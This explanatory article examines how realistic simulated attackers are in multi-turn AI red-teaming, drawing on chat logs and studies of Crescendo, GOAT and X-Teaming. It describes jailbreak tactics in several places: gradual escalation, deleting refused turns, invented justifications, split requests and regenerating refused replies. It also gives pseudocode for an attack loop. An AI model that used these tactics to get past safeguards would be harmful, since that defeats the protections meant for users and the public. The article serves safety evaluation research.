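# How realistic are simulated attackers in multi-turn safety tests of AI systems?

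## What is a simulated attacker, and what would make one realistic?

A simulated attacker is a script or a language model that plays a user trying to obtain a harmful result from an AI system. Developers run these attackers against chatbots, and against AI agents that can make payments, book things or write code for someone, and count how often the attack succeeds. This is a form of red teaming, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products". *STAR* (2024) adopts that definition and adds that red teaming differs from ordinary use because the tester intends the system to fail. Most published work now automates the tester. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 relied on software and 38 on people.

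Automation makes testing cheap, but a simulated attacker may not behave like the people who will later use the system. Whether it is realistic depends on how we define "realistic" and what the test is for.

### One test, from opening message to verdict

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The shop's instructions allow refunds within thirty days of purchase, and later requests go to a human clerk. Before launch, the shop wants to know whether a persistent customer could talk the chatbot into refunding a kettle bought four months ago.

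The chatbot is the target model, the system whose safety is being tested. The simulated attacker receives a goal (a refund for the kettle) and a few facts about the customer it plays. It opens with a polite request. The bot replies that the thirty days are over and offers to pass the case to a clerk. A user message and the bot's reply make up one turn. After each turn a judge, which may be a person, a model or a simple program, decides whether the harmful outcome has occurred. Here a program could check the shop's records for a payment, which is more reliable than reading the chat because a bot can write that it has "processed" a refund without having paid anyone. A stopping rule ends the conversation, for example when the judge finds a payment or after five turns.

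Designs differ at the second message. With a scripted follow-up, the tester writes that message before the conversation begins. Suppose the script has the customer say next that the kettle arrived broken. That makes sense if the bot has just flatly refused. If the bot had asked for the order number instead, the customer would give the same reply, and the conversation would stop making sense.

With a generated follow-up, a language model, which testers call an attacker model, reads the reply and then writes the next message. If it is offered a clerk, it might claim that a clerk has already approved the refund. If it is asked for an order number, it would supply one and wait. Adaptation means only that the next message depends on the last reply. The generated message need not be cleverer than the scripted one, or closer to what a customer would write.

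Systems in use have the same parts. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Meta in which an attacker model talks to a target for at most five turns. A judge model then checks whether any reply was unsafe.

### The score and the budget behind it

Such tests usually produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. An attempt covers everything the attacker does in pursuit of one goal, so the rate means little without the attempt budget, meaning the number of turns, retries and queries the attacker may use. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because published rates generally give the fraction of goals reached rather than the fraction of attacks that worked.

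If one try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tester allows *K* independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Suppose attacks on the refund bot succeed in 5% of conversations. Allowing the attacker ten conversations per goal instead of one raises its success rate from 5% to about 40% against the same bot.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in published work. One comparison gave a method 392 sampled replies per goal and its rival only one. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also sent 160 plain requests from another study, with no attack technique, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. With fifty replies per request, at a setting that makes replies more random, the success rate was 83%. The original study had reported 31% with one reply per request,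 though it used a different judge.

The number of attempts a simulation allows also reflects an assumption about how persistent people are. GOAT's best-known result, a 97% success rate against a Llama 3.1 model, allows ten separate conversations per goal. Some determined people would start over ten times, but probably not many would do so for something worth only as much as a kettle.

### Where simulated attackers came from

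Red teaming and user simulation developed separately. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming to American military simulations in the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Simulated users come from research on spoken dialogue systems, such as automated travel booking, where engineers had too few recorded conversations to train their systems. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes one of the earliest data-driven user simulators, from 1997, which predicted the user's next action from the preceding dialogue. The model had no information about what the user wanted, so its dialogues were unrealistic.

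*Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) compared simulators of this kind with a corpus of 697 real dialogues. It examined whether a simulator gives replies that a real user might have given at that point, and whether it reproduces the variety of a whole population of users instead of one average user. None of the simulators reproduced this variety, and simple statistics were enough to tell the synthetic dialogues from the real ones. The paper also warns that a simulator that always ends the conversation after the average number of turns earns a perfect score for dialogue length, even if everything it says is nonsense.

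*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) brought the two lines of work together. One model at DeepMind wrote questions for another, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions from an untrained attacker drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Rewarding the attacker for offensive replies raised the figure above 40%, but the attacker then mostly repeated one approach that worked. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, mostly in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. In a further experiment, the attacker model read the conversation so far and wrote follow-ups for up to eight turns. Offensive replies tended to become more common as these conversations went on, which a test of single messages could not have shown.

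In the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described human red teaming on a large scale. Its 324 paid crowdworkers tried to provoke Anthropic's models and produced 38,961 attacks, most of them one to four turns long. These conversations are an unusual record of human attackers, because about fifty workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and the interface showed two replies at every turn and asked for the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of finding a failure. The models in both studies are long out of date, so their failure rates can't be applied to current systems, but the arrangement of attacker, target and judge is still in use.

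By 2024, researchers were presenting resemblance to human users as an advantage of simulated attackers. Pavlova and colleagues objected that most automated methods search for a single perfect prompt, whereas people rephrase, retry and exploit the back-and-forth of a chat. They proposed GOAT to simulate such users. Its success rate measures how often it gets past models' safeguards and doesn't establish that it behaves like a person.

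### Four things "realistic" can mean

The most visible kind of realism is surface realism, which is how closely messages resemble human ones in wording, length and style. A simulated customer who types "still waiting on my refund" in lower case has more of it than one who writes three balanced paragraphs. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a framework for comparing simulated with real users, divides realism into eight dimensions. Three are at this surface level: message length, linguistic complexity and errors. The other five concern what users want, how they react to replies, and the emotions, personal details and knowledge they bring to the conversation.

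Some of those five already concern behavioural realism, which is how closely the simulated user's actions resemble a real user's. A customer who is told that the thirty days are over may insist, rephrase, change the subject, ask for a manager or leave. A simulator can imitate typing errors perfectly but never leave the conversation, as some real customers would.

Response sensitivity is the narrower matter of how much the user's next move changes when the target's reply changes. Suppose half of real customers give up after a refusal that explains the rule, but only a fifth do after a curt one. If the two refusals were equally common, a simulator that gave up 35% of the time after either one would match the overall rate but would be no help in choosing between them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines this kind of dependence by comparing what real and simulated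 users do after a model disagrees with them. It uses the same openings of real conversations for both, so differences in the earlier conversation can't explain differences in the response.

Predictive validity is how well failures found in simulation predict failures with real people. It can vary independently of the qualities above. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for testing simulated users of search engines, notes that a simulator can pass every behavioural check and still favour particular system designs. In its experiments, similarity to real users in click depth predicted correct system rankings roughly five times as well as a classifier's score, and the classifier had picked up stylistic quirks of particular datasets. *SimEval-IR* concludes that realism is necessary but not sufficient for a valid test. "Necessary" may be too strong, because a crude script could in principle rank two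 refund bots correctly if it happened to provoke the same failures as customers do.

How much realism a tester needs also depends on the use. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) suggests that believable simulated users may be good enough for brainstorming what could go wrong, but finds current methods too unreliable for estimating quantities. The simulated users often applied security rules more strictly than people do. In one test, real people disclosed more about themselves when they had explicit control over their data, but some of the simulations showed the opposite effect.

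### The strongest attacker or the usual one

Worst-case and representative tests need different simulated attackers, even when they use the same target, judge and refund scenario. A worst-case test measures what the strongest plausible attacker could achieve, while a representative test estimates how often failures occur with a stated population of users.

Worst-case testing can find rare failures that random testing would probably miss. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it, and if a powerful adversary can't, that is strong evidence that the system won't fail by chance either. Rare failures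 matter when a system is used at scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests.

For this purpose, an attacker better than any human is useful. OpenAI built one for a related task, prompt injection, in which hostile instructions sit in a web page or file that an AI agent reads. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker against defenders that improved alongside it, and it found more successful attacks than human red-teamers did. Less than a year earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) described humans as often the most effective adversaries. A weak attacker's failure is little evidence that a system is safe, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding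 no risks does not show that the risks are low.

The word "plausible" in the definition matters because strength alone is not enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that an attacker that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind a model is. Unlike any customer of the kettle shop, GPT-Red can try out attacks on the defender before submitting one, and it often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words.

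In a representative test, the same abilities make the estimate unreliable. Suppose one customer in a thousand tries to cheat the refund bot, and most of those stop at the first refusal. If an attacker model gets its refund 60% of the time, that rate is almost useless for estimating how much money the shop will lose. The test can also underestimate risk, because a fluent attacker that always pursues its goal will not send the confused or furious messages that might make the bot fail by accident. The test can miss these failures even when the attacker's success rate is high.

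Representative tests do exist, and one prominent example does not use a simulated user. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the new model writes a fresh final reply to recent conversations in place of the old model's. Across about 1.3 million conversations and twenty kinds of undesired behaviour, the predicted rates typically differed from those observed after release by a factor of 1.5. A companion post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports that for behaviours whose rates changed markedly, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI presents it as an addition to red teaming. It also tests only one reply per conversation.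 Testing more would require a new user message, because the recorded one answered the old model's reply. In preliminary experiments, however, OpenAI saw no meaningful gain from simulating more turns.

Human testers can also behave differently from real users. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) draws on more than 17,000 messages to and from educational chatbots, many from teachers testing bots they had built. The teachers' tests covered 91% of the desired kinds of use that later appeared, but only 26% of the adversarial ones. In 92% of the cases where a bot gave away the answers, its instructions already forbade it. The teachers had written that rule but tested the bots by acting as cooperative students. The paper's remedy is to take the adversarial categories from records of what earlier students tried.

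## How do real people escalate when a chatbot refuses them?

A customer whose refund request a shop's chatbot has refused may insist, rephrase, change the subject or give up. They may also invent a justification, start a new chat or split the request into smaller ones that each look harmless. A realistic simulation would have to match how often people make each of these moves. Logs of real conversations give frequencies for some of them, but the people in the logs are not typical customers.

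### After the refusal

Refusals are uncommon in public logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts them at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a research website where visitors could try many models, and under 1% in WildChat, which comes from a free chatbot running OpenAI's models. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reports higher rates, from 6% to 22% of replies for individual LMSYS models. It also counts refusals that cite a lack of ability, which may explain part of the difference.

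Kireyev then used a language model to classify users' second messages in conversations where a moderation filter had given the opening message at least a slight risk score. The table compares messages that followed a refusal with those that followed an answer. "Jailbreak tactics" are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules.

| User's second message | After a refusal | After an answer |
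|---|---|---|
| Retries, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Uses jailbreak tactics, manipulation or threats | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

These percentages leave out the most common reaction, which was to write nothing more. By Kireyev's counts, about 22,200 conversations began with a refusal, and only 3,046 (14%) continued. About 7% of all the refused conversations led to a retry in the same chat, and about 2% led to jailbreak tactics. Another 2% continued with an empty message, which makes the chatbot produce a new reply. In a spot check of one model's conversations, that reply often contained what the model had just refused to write.

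Many of these people would have left anyway. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. Kireyev estimated the effect of the refusal itself by comparing near-identical requests that got different responses. Judging by the figures for a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023, 14% of users wrote again after a refusal, and 28% would have done so after an answer. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of 13 combinations of model and log, and had no clear effect in the other six. The length of the refusal may also matter. With the same GPT-4 Turbo model, short refusals lowered the chance by 17 points and long ones by 10, though the margins of error overlap.

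People who leave a chat have not always given up. One WildChat user sent the same well-known jailbreak text twice in a month, abandoned the chat in which the model refused and continued the one in which it complied. Anyone counting conversations would record the abandoned chat as a user who gave up. In the three largest groups of risky WildChat conversations, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs of similar requests came from a single internet address. Kireyev was searching for such pairs, so the figures don't estimate how many people start again, but they show that some people persist across chats.

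Many people seem to arrive with a prepared jailbreak, while anger builds up during the chat. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English LMSYS conversations for phrases that signal coercion or hostility. Coercive phrases, such as jailbreak instructions and aggressive demands, appeared in 1.14% of opening messages and 0.53% of second messages, then rose back to 0.74% by the twelfth. Insults, threats and profanity rose from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. Many matches were false alarms, especially for profanity, so the trends are more informative than the levels. The odds of a hostile message were about twice as high after a refusal, but this may simply be because more hostile users make the requests that get refused.

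Inventing a justification takes no expertise. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) asked people to jailbreak models and found that novices thought of disguising their intentions on their own. Nine out of 46 participants opened with a plain request for something unethical. But in a log, an invented justification looks much like an honest one. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become more helpful when a harmless user clarifies a request, and it uses a model to write the user's messages. That model's instructions include making the question "sound safer and more legitimate" by describing the user's real situation, and a liar would do the same by describing a false one.

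Split requests are even harder to count. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guarding the Guardrails* that a user can spread harmful intent over several messages that look innocent. A judge that classifies a single message, as in Kireyev's study, would probably label a fragment as rephrasing or a new topic.

### Are jailbreaks more complex than ordinary conversations?

The largest study of human attackers in public logs measures the complexity of their writing. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) assembled 2,224,629 conversations from six datasets. Nearly two million came from LMSYS and WildChat, and the rest included ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and records from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The researchers applied twelve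 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and compressibility, to a sample of 103,981 conversations, which they balanced across datasets and conversation types as far as the data allowed.

Jailbreaks and normal use differed very little in complexity, although the researchers had expected jailbreaks to be more complex. The effect size, Cliff's delta, averaged 0.016 over 36 comparisons among normal conversations, successful jailbreaks and failed ones. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. If there are no ties, 0.016 means that one group has the higher value about 51% of the time.

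Only three of the 36 comparisons exceeded 0.15 in either direction, and the largest, for length, was 0.20, so the average is not the result of large positive and negative differences cancelling out. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of normal conversation, and that limited human ingenuity holds attackers back.

That conclusion depends on what the paper counted as a jailbreak. Because intent is difficult to measure in logs, the paper used toxicity scores from automatic classifiers, with a threshold of 0.5. A conversation was a successful jailbreak if both the user's messages and the model's replies were toxic, a failed one if only the user's messages were toxic, and normal otherwise. A novelist who asks for an insulting line of dialogue can therefore count as an attacker. Someone who politely extracts instructions for a weapon counts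 as a normal user, as does a polite user who obtains a toxic reply, even though the paper defines jailbreaking by its harmful outcome.

Zeng and colleagues provide a partial check, because they examine LMSYS conversations using the same OpenAI moderation labels that Creo and colleagues used for that dataset. Of 31,755 user messages that matched the phrases for coercion or hostility, the moderation filter flagged only 39% in any category. An instruction to ignore all rules contains nothing toxic, so a toxicity filter tends to miss it. The filter also flagged many messages that were not attacks. In a sample of 223 messages that it had labelled as harassment and the phrase search had missed, only 8% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked for toxic content, such as racist jokes. The phrase search also makes many errors, but its jailbreak matches were correct 82% of the time.

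Attackers mislabelled as normal would hardly change the normal group, which makes up 95% of the full collection, but leaving them out would skew the jailbreak group because they are the inconspicuous ones. Text complexity is also a poor guide to strategy, since five plain questions can add up to a clever attack. The study is good evidence that toxic conversations look much like other conversations on the surface, but weak evidence that human ingenuity is limited. A simulated attacker's messages should probably not be much more elaborate than ordinary ones.

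### Who is missing from each source

Public logs record people pursuing their own goals, which most organised tests do not. But Kireyev warns that visitors to LMSYS and WildChat are disproportionately enthusiasts and testers. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) add in *JailbreakHunter* that anonymous public platforms typically attract more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones, and that malicious users often keep their working prompts private. So the logs probably contain too many casual attackers and too few serious ones. LMSYS also has no user identifiers, so researchers cannot follow one person from chat to chat.

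Zeng and colleagues found that even within one website, LMSYS, the share of conversations with harassment varied thirteenfold between models. Most of this variation was already present in the opening message, before the model had replied. Some models attracted more hostile users, so a simulator built from one model's logs may misrepresent another model's users.

Some people who share jailbreaks online refine them for months, a persistence that single conversations cannot show. *Do Anything Now* (2023) identified 131 online communities that share jailbreaks and 803 accounts that created or shared jailbreak prompts. Of these accounts, 28 kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. But a collection of finished prompts omits most of the failed attempts and reveals little about people's motives. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) used interviews to study the motives and strategies of expert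 users. Such interviews can explain why someone changed tactics, but they depend on memory and on people who are willing to talk, which probably excludes most criminals.

Competitions produce far more attacks. HackAPrompt, a global contest, yielded about 600,000 adversarial prompts, according to Giarrusso and colleagues, who ran a smaller challenge themselves. They gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack an Italian language model. The students produced 1,364 conversations, about 28 each, with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts per conversation, so they typically made a short attack and then started afresh. The organisers also chose the goals, such as making the model reveal a hidden word. Contestants have a reason to keep going that a disappointed customer lacks, and people who would give up after one refusal are unlikely to enter.

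Prizes and instructions can change behaviour in other ways. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, incentives ranged from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to help make AI safe, and time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions described a single risk in detail, while others only asked people to make the AI behave badly. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers rewrote instructions from five human exercises and gave them to an attacker model. The model succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. This experiment does not show that people respond in the same way.

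The data of Creo and colleagues may show such an effect among people. Of the datasets they compared, those from the 2023 and 2024 DEF CON events differed most, with an effect size of 0.45 for conversation length. Since the two events drew on one community, they read this as a sign that attackers are much the same everywhere. Another explanation is that each event's format changed how that community wrote.

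Paid experts can spend longer on an attack and explain it afterwards. The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset includes red-teamers' notes on their strategies. Such records show what skilled people can do when it is their job, but they include few amateurs and no one who loses interest.

Reports of real misuse provide the closest evidence on people who intend harm. On 4 August 2026 the security group Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a blog post by a company that builds AI guardrails, quotes Talos's main finding: "most of the time it was a simple 'I'm allowed to do this'". Talos found no sophisticated encoding. This is closer to the novices' invented justifications than to the elaborate attacks in research papers. But the logs come only from attackers whose computers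 exposed them, and more careful attackers may work differently. AI developers' misuse reports are similarly limited because they cover only accounts that the developer caught and chose to write about. They can show that a tactic occurs, but not how common it is.

### Attackers on the payroll

An organisation that tests its own system can choose attackers who resemble its users. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming, and found that few of them drew on research about users. One exception was a firm that recruits particularly aggressive users, whom it calls "high-quality users", to work on disruptive tasks alongside its professional red-teamers. These users may have habits that the professionals lack, but they can't represent the firm's ordinary customers, because the firm selects them for aggression and trains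 them.

Eleven of the 15 red-teamers in the main round of interviews had high expectations of automation but did not rely on the tools available to them, which they called inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One explained that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking. That complaint is about automated judges, so we can't conclude from the interviews that red-teamers found simulated attackers unrealistic. The interviews also predate systems such as GPT-Red. Some participants did use AI for narrower tasks, and one had ChatGPT rewrite pieces of misinformation into many variants.

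Human red teams also had problems. One participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. An outside expert on a government project worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, writing prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. Another participant said red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it in predictable ways.

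Many real users paste in the same jailbreak texts, so when Zeng and colleagues searched for jailbreak phrases, their 6,403 matches contained only 2,199 distinct texts. In one case, a red team's manager told the team to skip any strategy already documented online, assuming engineers had fixed it. A red team that avoids old attacks may find new weaknesses, but it is a poor model of users who copy and paste.

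### Which human adversary?

Human adversaries belong to several populations, which may respond differently to the same system. Kireyev estimated the effect of refusals from GPT-4o in two samples of WildChat conversations, including only those whose opening message exceeded the same risk threshold. A refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 7.6 percentage points in one sample and 2.9 in the other. The margins of error overlap, but Kireyev takes the gap as a sign that the effect depends partly on who the users are.

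Hostile users may not be trying to extract anything from a chatbot. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments online, to encourage them to reflect. About 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, including swearing and attempts to jailbreak the bot, and many participants gave up. That share was 29% in the first wave and 11% in the second, which used a different conversational approach.

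Security testers use a threat model to describe who might attack and how. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red teams for failing to emulate real adversaries and advises them to define an explicit threat model "with as much specificity as possible". Calling a simulated attacker realistic likewise means little without naming the population it is supposed to resemble. An attacker model that leaves after one refusal may resemble a WildChat visitor, while one that refines its prompts for months may resemble the 28 persistent accounts in the jailbreak communities. For the refund bot, the relevant population is customers who want their money back, and none of these sources records how they behave.

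## How does an automated attacker choose its next message?

A customer who meets a refusal decides by habit or mood what to write next, and whether to write at all. An automated attacker needs an explicit procedure for both decisions. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, treat existing multi-turn attacks as variations on one procedure. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
notes = empty      # everything the attacker has tried
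chat  = empty      # what the target can see

while the attempt budget lasts:
    message  = attacker(goal, notes)
    reply    = target(chat, message)
    feedback = judge(goal, reply)
    add message, reply and feedback to notes

    if the goal is reached: record a success and stop
    otherwise choose one:
        continue:  add message and reply to chat
        retry:     leave chat as it was
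        restart:   empty chat
        give up:   record a failure and stop

record a failure
```

The procedure keeps two records because the attacker and the target may see different histories. After a retry, for example, the target's refusal is gone from the chat but remains in the attacker's notes. Of the options in the loop, giving up is closest to what people do in public logs, but none of the three attackers described below (Crescendo, X-Teaming and GOAT) gives up before its budget runs out.

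### From a fixed script to free choice

The design that gives the attacker the least freedom is a script of fixed messages. A script is cheap to run and gives every target the same test, but it breaks when a message refers to something the target never wrote. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) reports this problem with Crescendo, an attack that opens with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful goal in small steps. The researchers sent GPT-4 and Gemini Pro questions that had worked on other models, leaving them unchanged even when they referred to the original model's answers. The reused questions still succeeded at least 90% of the time for an article of election misinformation, but almost never for two other tasks. Testing only a script's opening message may also reveal little. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that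 attackers of AI agents succeeded at most 1% of the time when only the first message counted.

Crescendo's automated version uses one fixed tactic but writes new wording at each turn. The attacker model, GPT-4 in the original tests, receives the goal, a description of the tactic with examples, the target's latest reply, and a log of earlier questions with summaries of the answers. It then writes a question that builds on the latest reply. The method depends on the attacker model complying, and GPT-4 sometimes refused to write the attack or to judge the result. Because the tactic is fixed, the method doesn't simulate a user who starts politely, loses patience and tries threats.

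Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler attacker of this type in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. It receives a category of harm and the conversation so far, and writes another message on the same subject until the conversation has five turns. They kept its instructions short because the conversation already supplied most of the context.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker that can also change its plan. It divides the work among four models or roles. A planner takes the goal and writes a set of plans, each with an invented persona, a situation, an approach and a path from a neutral topic to the harmful one. An attacker writes each message from the plan, the conversation and the latest score. A verifier scores every reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance), and if the score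 drops, an optimiser rewrites the message. If a plan ends without success and turns remain, the planner extends it.

The extension keeps the original persona and situation, so the attacker can undo a poor initial choice only by abandoning the conversation for another plan. Attacks may also become less effective when conversations run too long. Against a small Llama model with extra safety training, the success rate rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the longer history dilutes the context. However, these percentages are all consistent with a test set of 41 goals. If so, the decline is only two goals and could easily be due to chance.

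GOAT, Meta's system, lets its attacker model choose its tactics at every turn. The model receives the goal, descriptions of seven techniques and the whole conversation, including its own earlier reasoning. It then writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal, a strategy and a message. Only the message goes to the target. The attacker can combine techniques or switch between them, but it is limited to the seven unless it invents another. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, it overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical scenario and varied its tactics more by the last turn.

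This freedom makes the attacker model's task difficult. Pavlova and colleagues report that a model sometimes replies to the description of a strategy instead of carrying out the strategy, and that a model with safety training is less likely to hold such conversations. They limited conversations to five turns to fit the smallest target's memory, which may leave the attacker too few turns to recover from a bad opening. GOAT beat Crescendo under this limit, but Crescendo escalates gradually and its inventors normally gave it ten rounds, so the limit probably hurt its results more.

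### What the software can do that a person cannot

People who attack a chatbot see its replies and have to guess whether they are getting closer to success. Crescendo and X-Teaming receive a judge's score after every turn. Crescendo's score includes a verdict on success and the percentage of the task that the reply accomplished. In a test of X-Teaming on a small Llama model, allowing one score-guided rewrite per turn raised the success rate from 70.7% to 92.7%. GOAT uses no judge during the conversation and has the attacker model assess its own progress, which is closer to what a person does. It also makes a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo.

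An attacker that searches until the judge reports success will also find the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently of one another. An attacker that collects fifty harmless replies has a 64% chance of at least one false success. Judges make such errors in practice. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) ran automated Crescendo attacks against a model with circuit breakers, a defence that had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% in an earlier study. The judge counted 54.2% of the Crescendo attacks as successful. The model judges did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand to check that those attacks met it.

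Software can also delete a refusal. When the target refuses a question, Crescendo removes that question from the chat and tries a different one, up to ten times. People can sometimes do something similar. Russinovich and colleagues deleted refused questions by hand in chat services that let users edit their messages, and some of the WildChat users in Kireyev's study asked for a new reply after a refusal. But a customer of the refund bot would probably have no edit button, and opening a new chat would lose the earlier conversation along with the refusal.

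The multilingual study by Singhania and colleagues suggests that an opening refusal can make later unsafe replies much less likely. Across six target models and seven languages, 54.7% of conversations produced an unsafe reply within five turns. Among the 29% of conversations that opened with a refusal, only 6.64% did. The researchers attribute this to the refusal remaining in the context until the end of the conversation.

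The gap between those two figures exaggerates the effect, because the overall rate includes conversations in which the first reply was unsafe (about 30.5% of the total), and a conversation that opens with a refusal cannot be one of them. The study's averages imply that about 55% of the conversations that opened with a harmless answer later turned unsafe, which is close to the overall rate only by coincidence. Comparing 55% with 6.64% still doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal, because models tend to refuse the most blatant requests, which might have failed anyway. Models refused 49% of direct questions from a public test set, compared with 12% of openings written by the study's human testers.

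Russinovich and colleagues tested deletion more directly by running Crescendo against GPT-4 with a limit of zero, five or ten deleted refusals. With no deletions, the attack obtained the election article every time, but an extremist manifesto was hard to obtain. Extra turns only partly made up for the lack of deletions. So if a service doesn't let users delete refusals, testing it with a simulated attacker that can delete them may greatly overstate the danger for some requests and barely change the result for others.

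Automated attackers also have the advantage of easy retries, because software can hold ten conversations at once and does not tire. In tests on fifty tasks, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 in an average of 56.2% of runs, but at least one of ten runs succeeded on 98% of the tasks. The gain from retrying depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. PAIR, an older method that refines a single message, succeeded in 40% of runs. If every task had been equally hard, ten independent runs would have produced at least one success on 99% of tasks. They did so on only 76%, so PAIR must have failed nearly every time on some tasks. We therefore need results for individual tasks to convert between the success rate of a user who tries once and that of an attacker that tries ten times.

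X-Teaming's largest configuration goes much further, allowing fifty plans of up to ten turns each, or up to 500 messages in pursuit of one goal, before counting rewrites. That configuration produced the paper's 96.2% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Successful conversations took about four turns on average, not counting any failed ones before them.

### How the stopping rule shapes the data

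An attacker that never gives up produces an odd distribution of conversation lengths, because all its failed attacks run to the turn limit. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four target models, ending each attack as soon as a judge's score passed a threshold, or after eight turns. About 70% succeeded, in 3.3 turns on average, and every failure lasted exactly eight turns.

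The researchers tested whether the path of a conversation predicts if an attack will succeed. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content, measured the path the conversation traced through these numbers, and trained simple classifiers on the measurements. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen success had a 99% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. But the classifiers separated successes from failures mostly by recognising the conversation's length. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because longer conversations also trace longer paths.

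Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, so a weak signal remained, and some of it was present after two turns. They estimate that length had supplied about 95% of the original signal. Only about one in eight successful attacks had lasted six turns, so the later results describe unusually slow successes.

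The failed attacks in this simulation are the longest conversations in the data. Among people, failed attempts are probably shorter than successful ones, since most of the refused users in Kireyev's logs left at once. A monitoring system trained on the simulated attacks could learn to treat a long conversation as a failing attack, and would then misjudge the few people who persist until they succeed.

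Deleted turns also distort the record, because each of these attacks could delete up to two exchanges and the saved conversations omit them. Anyone who compared the transcripts with human ones would see a smoother escalation, with fewer refusals, than the attacker experienced. GOAT and the multilingual attacker normally run for a fixed number of turns whether or not they succeed, so the length of their conversations is almost no guide to the outcome. A study of how long attackers persist would get three different answers from these datasets and from Kireyev's logs, and only in the logs would conversation length reflect someone's decision to stop.

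### The same attacks on equal budgets

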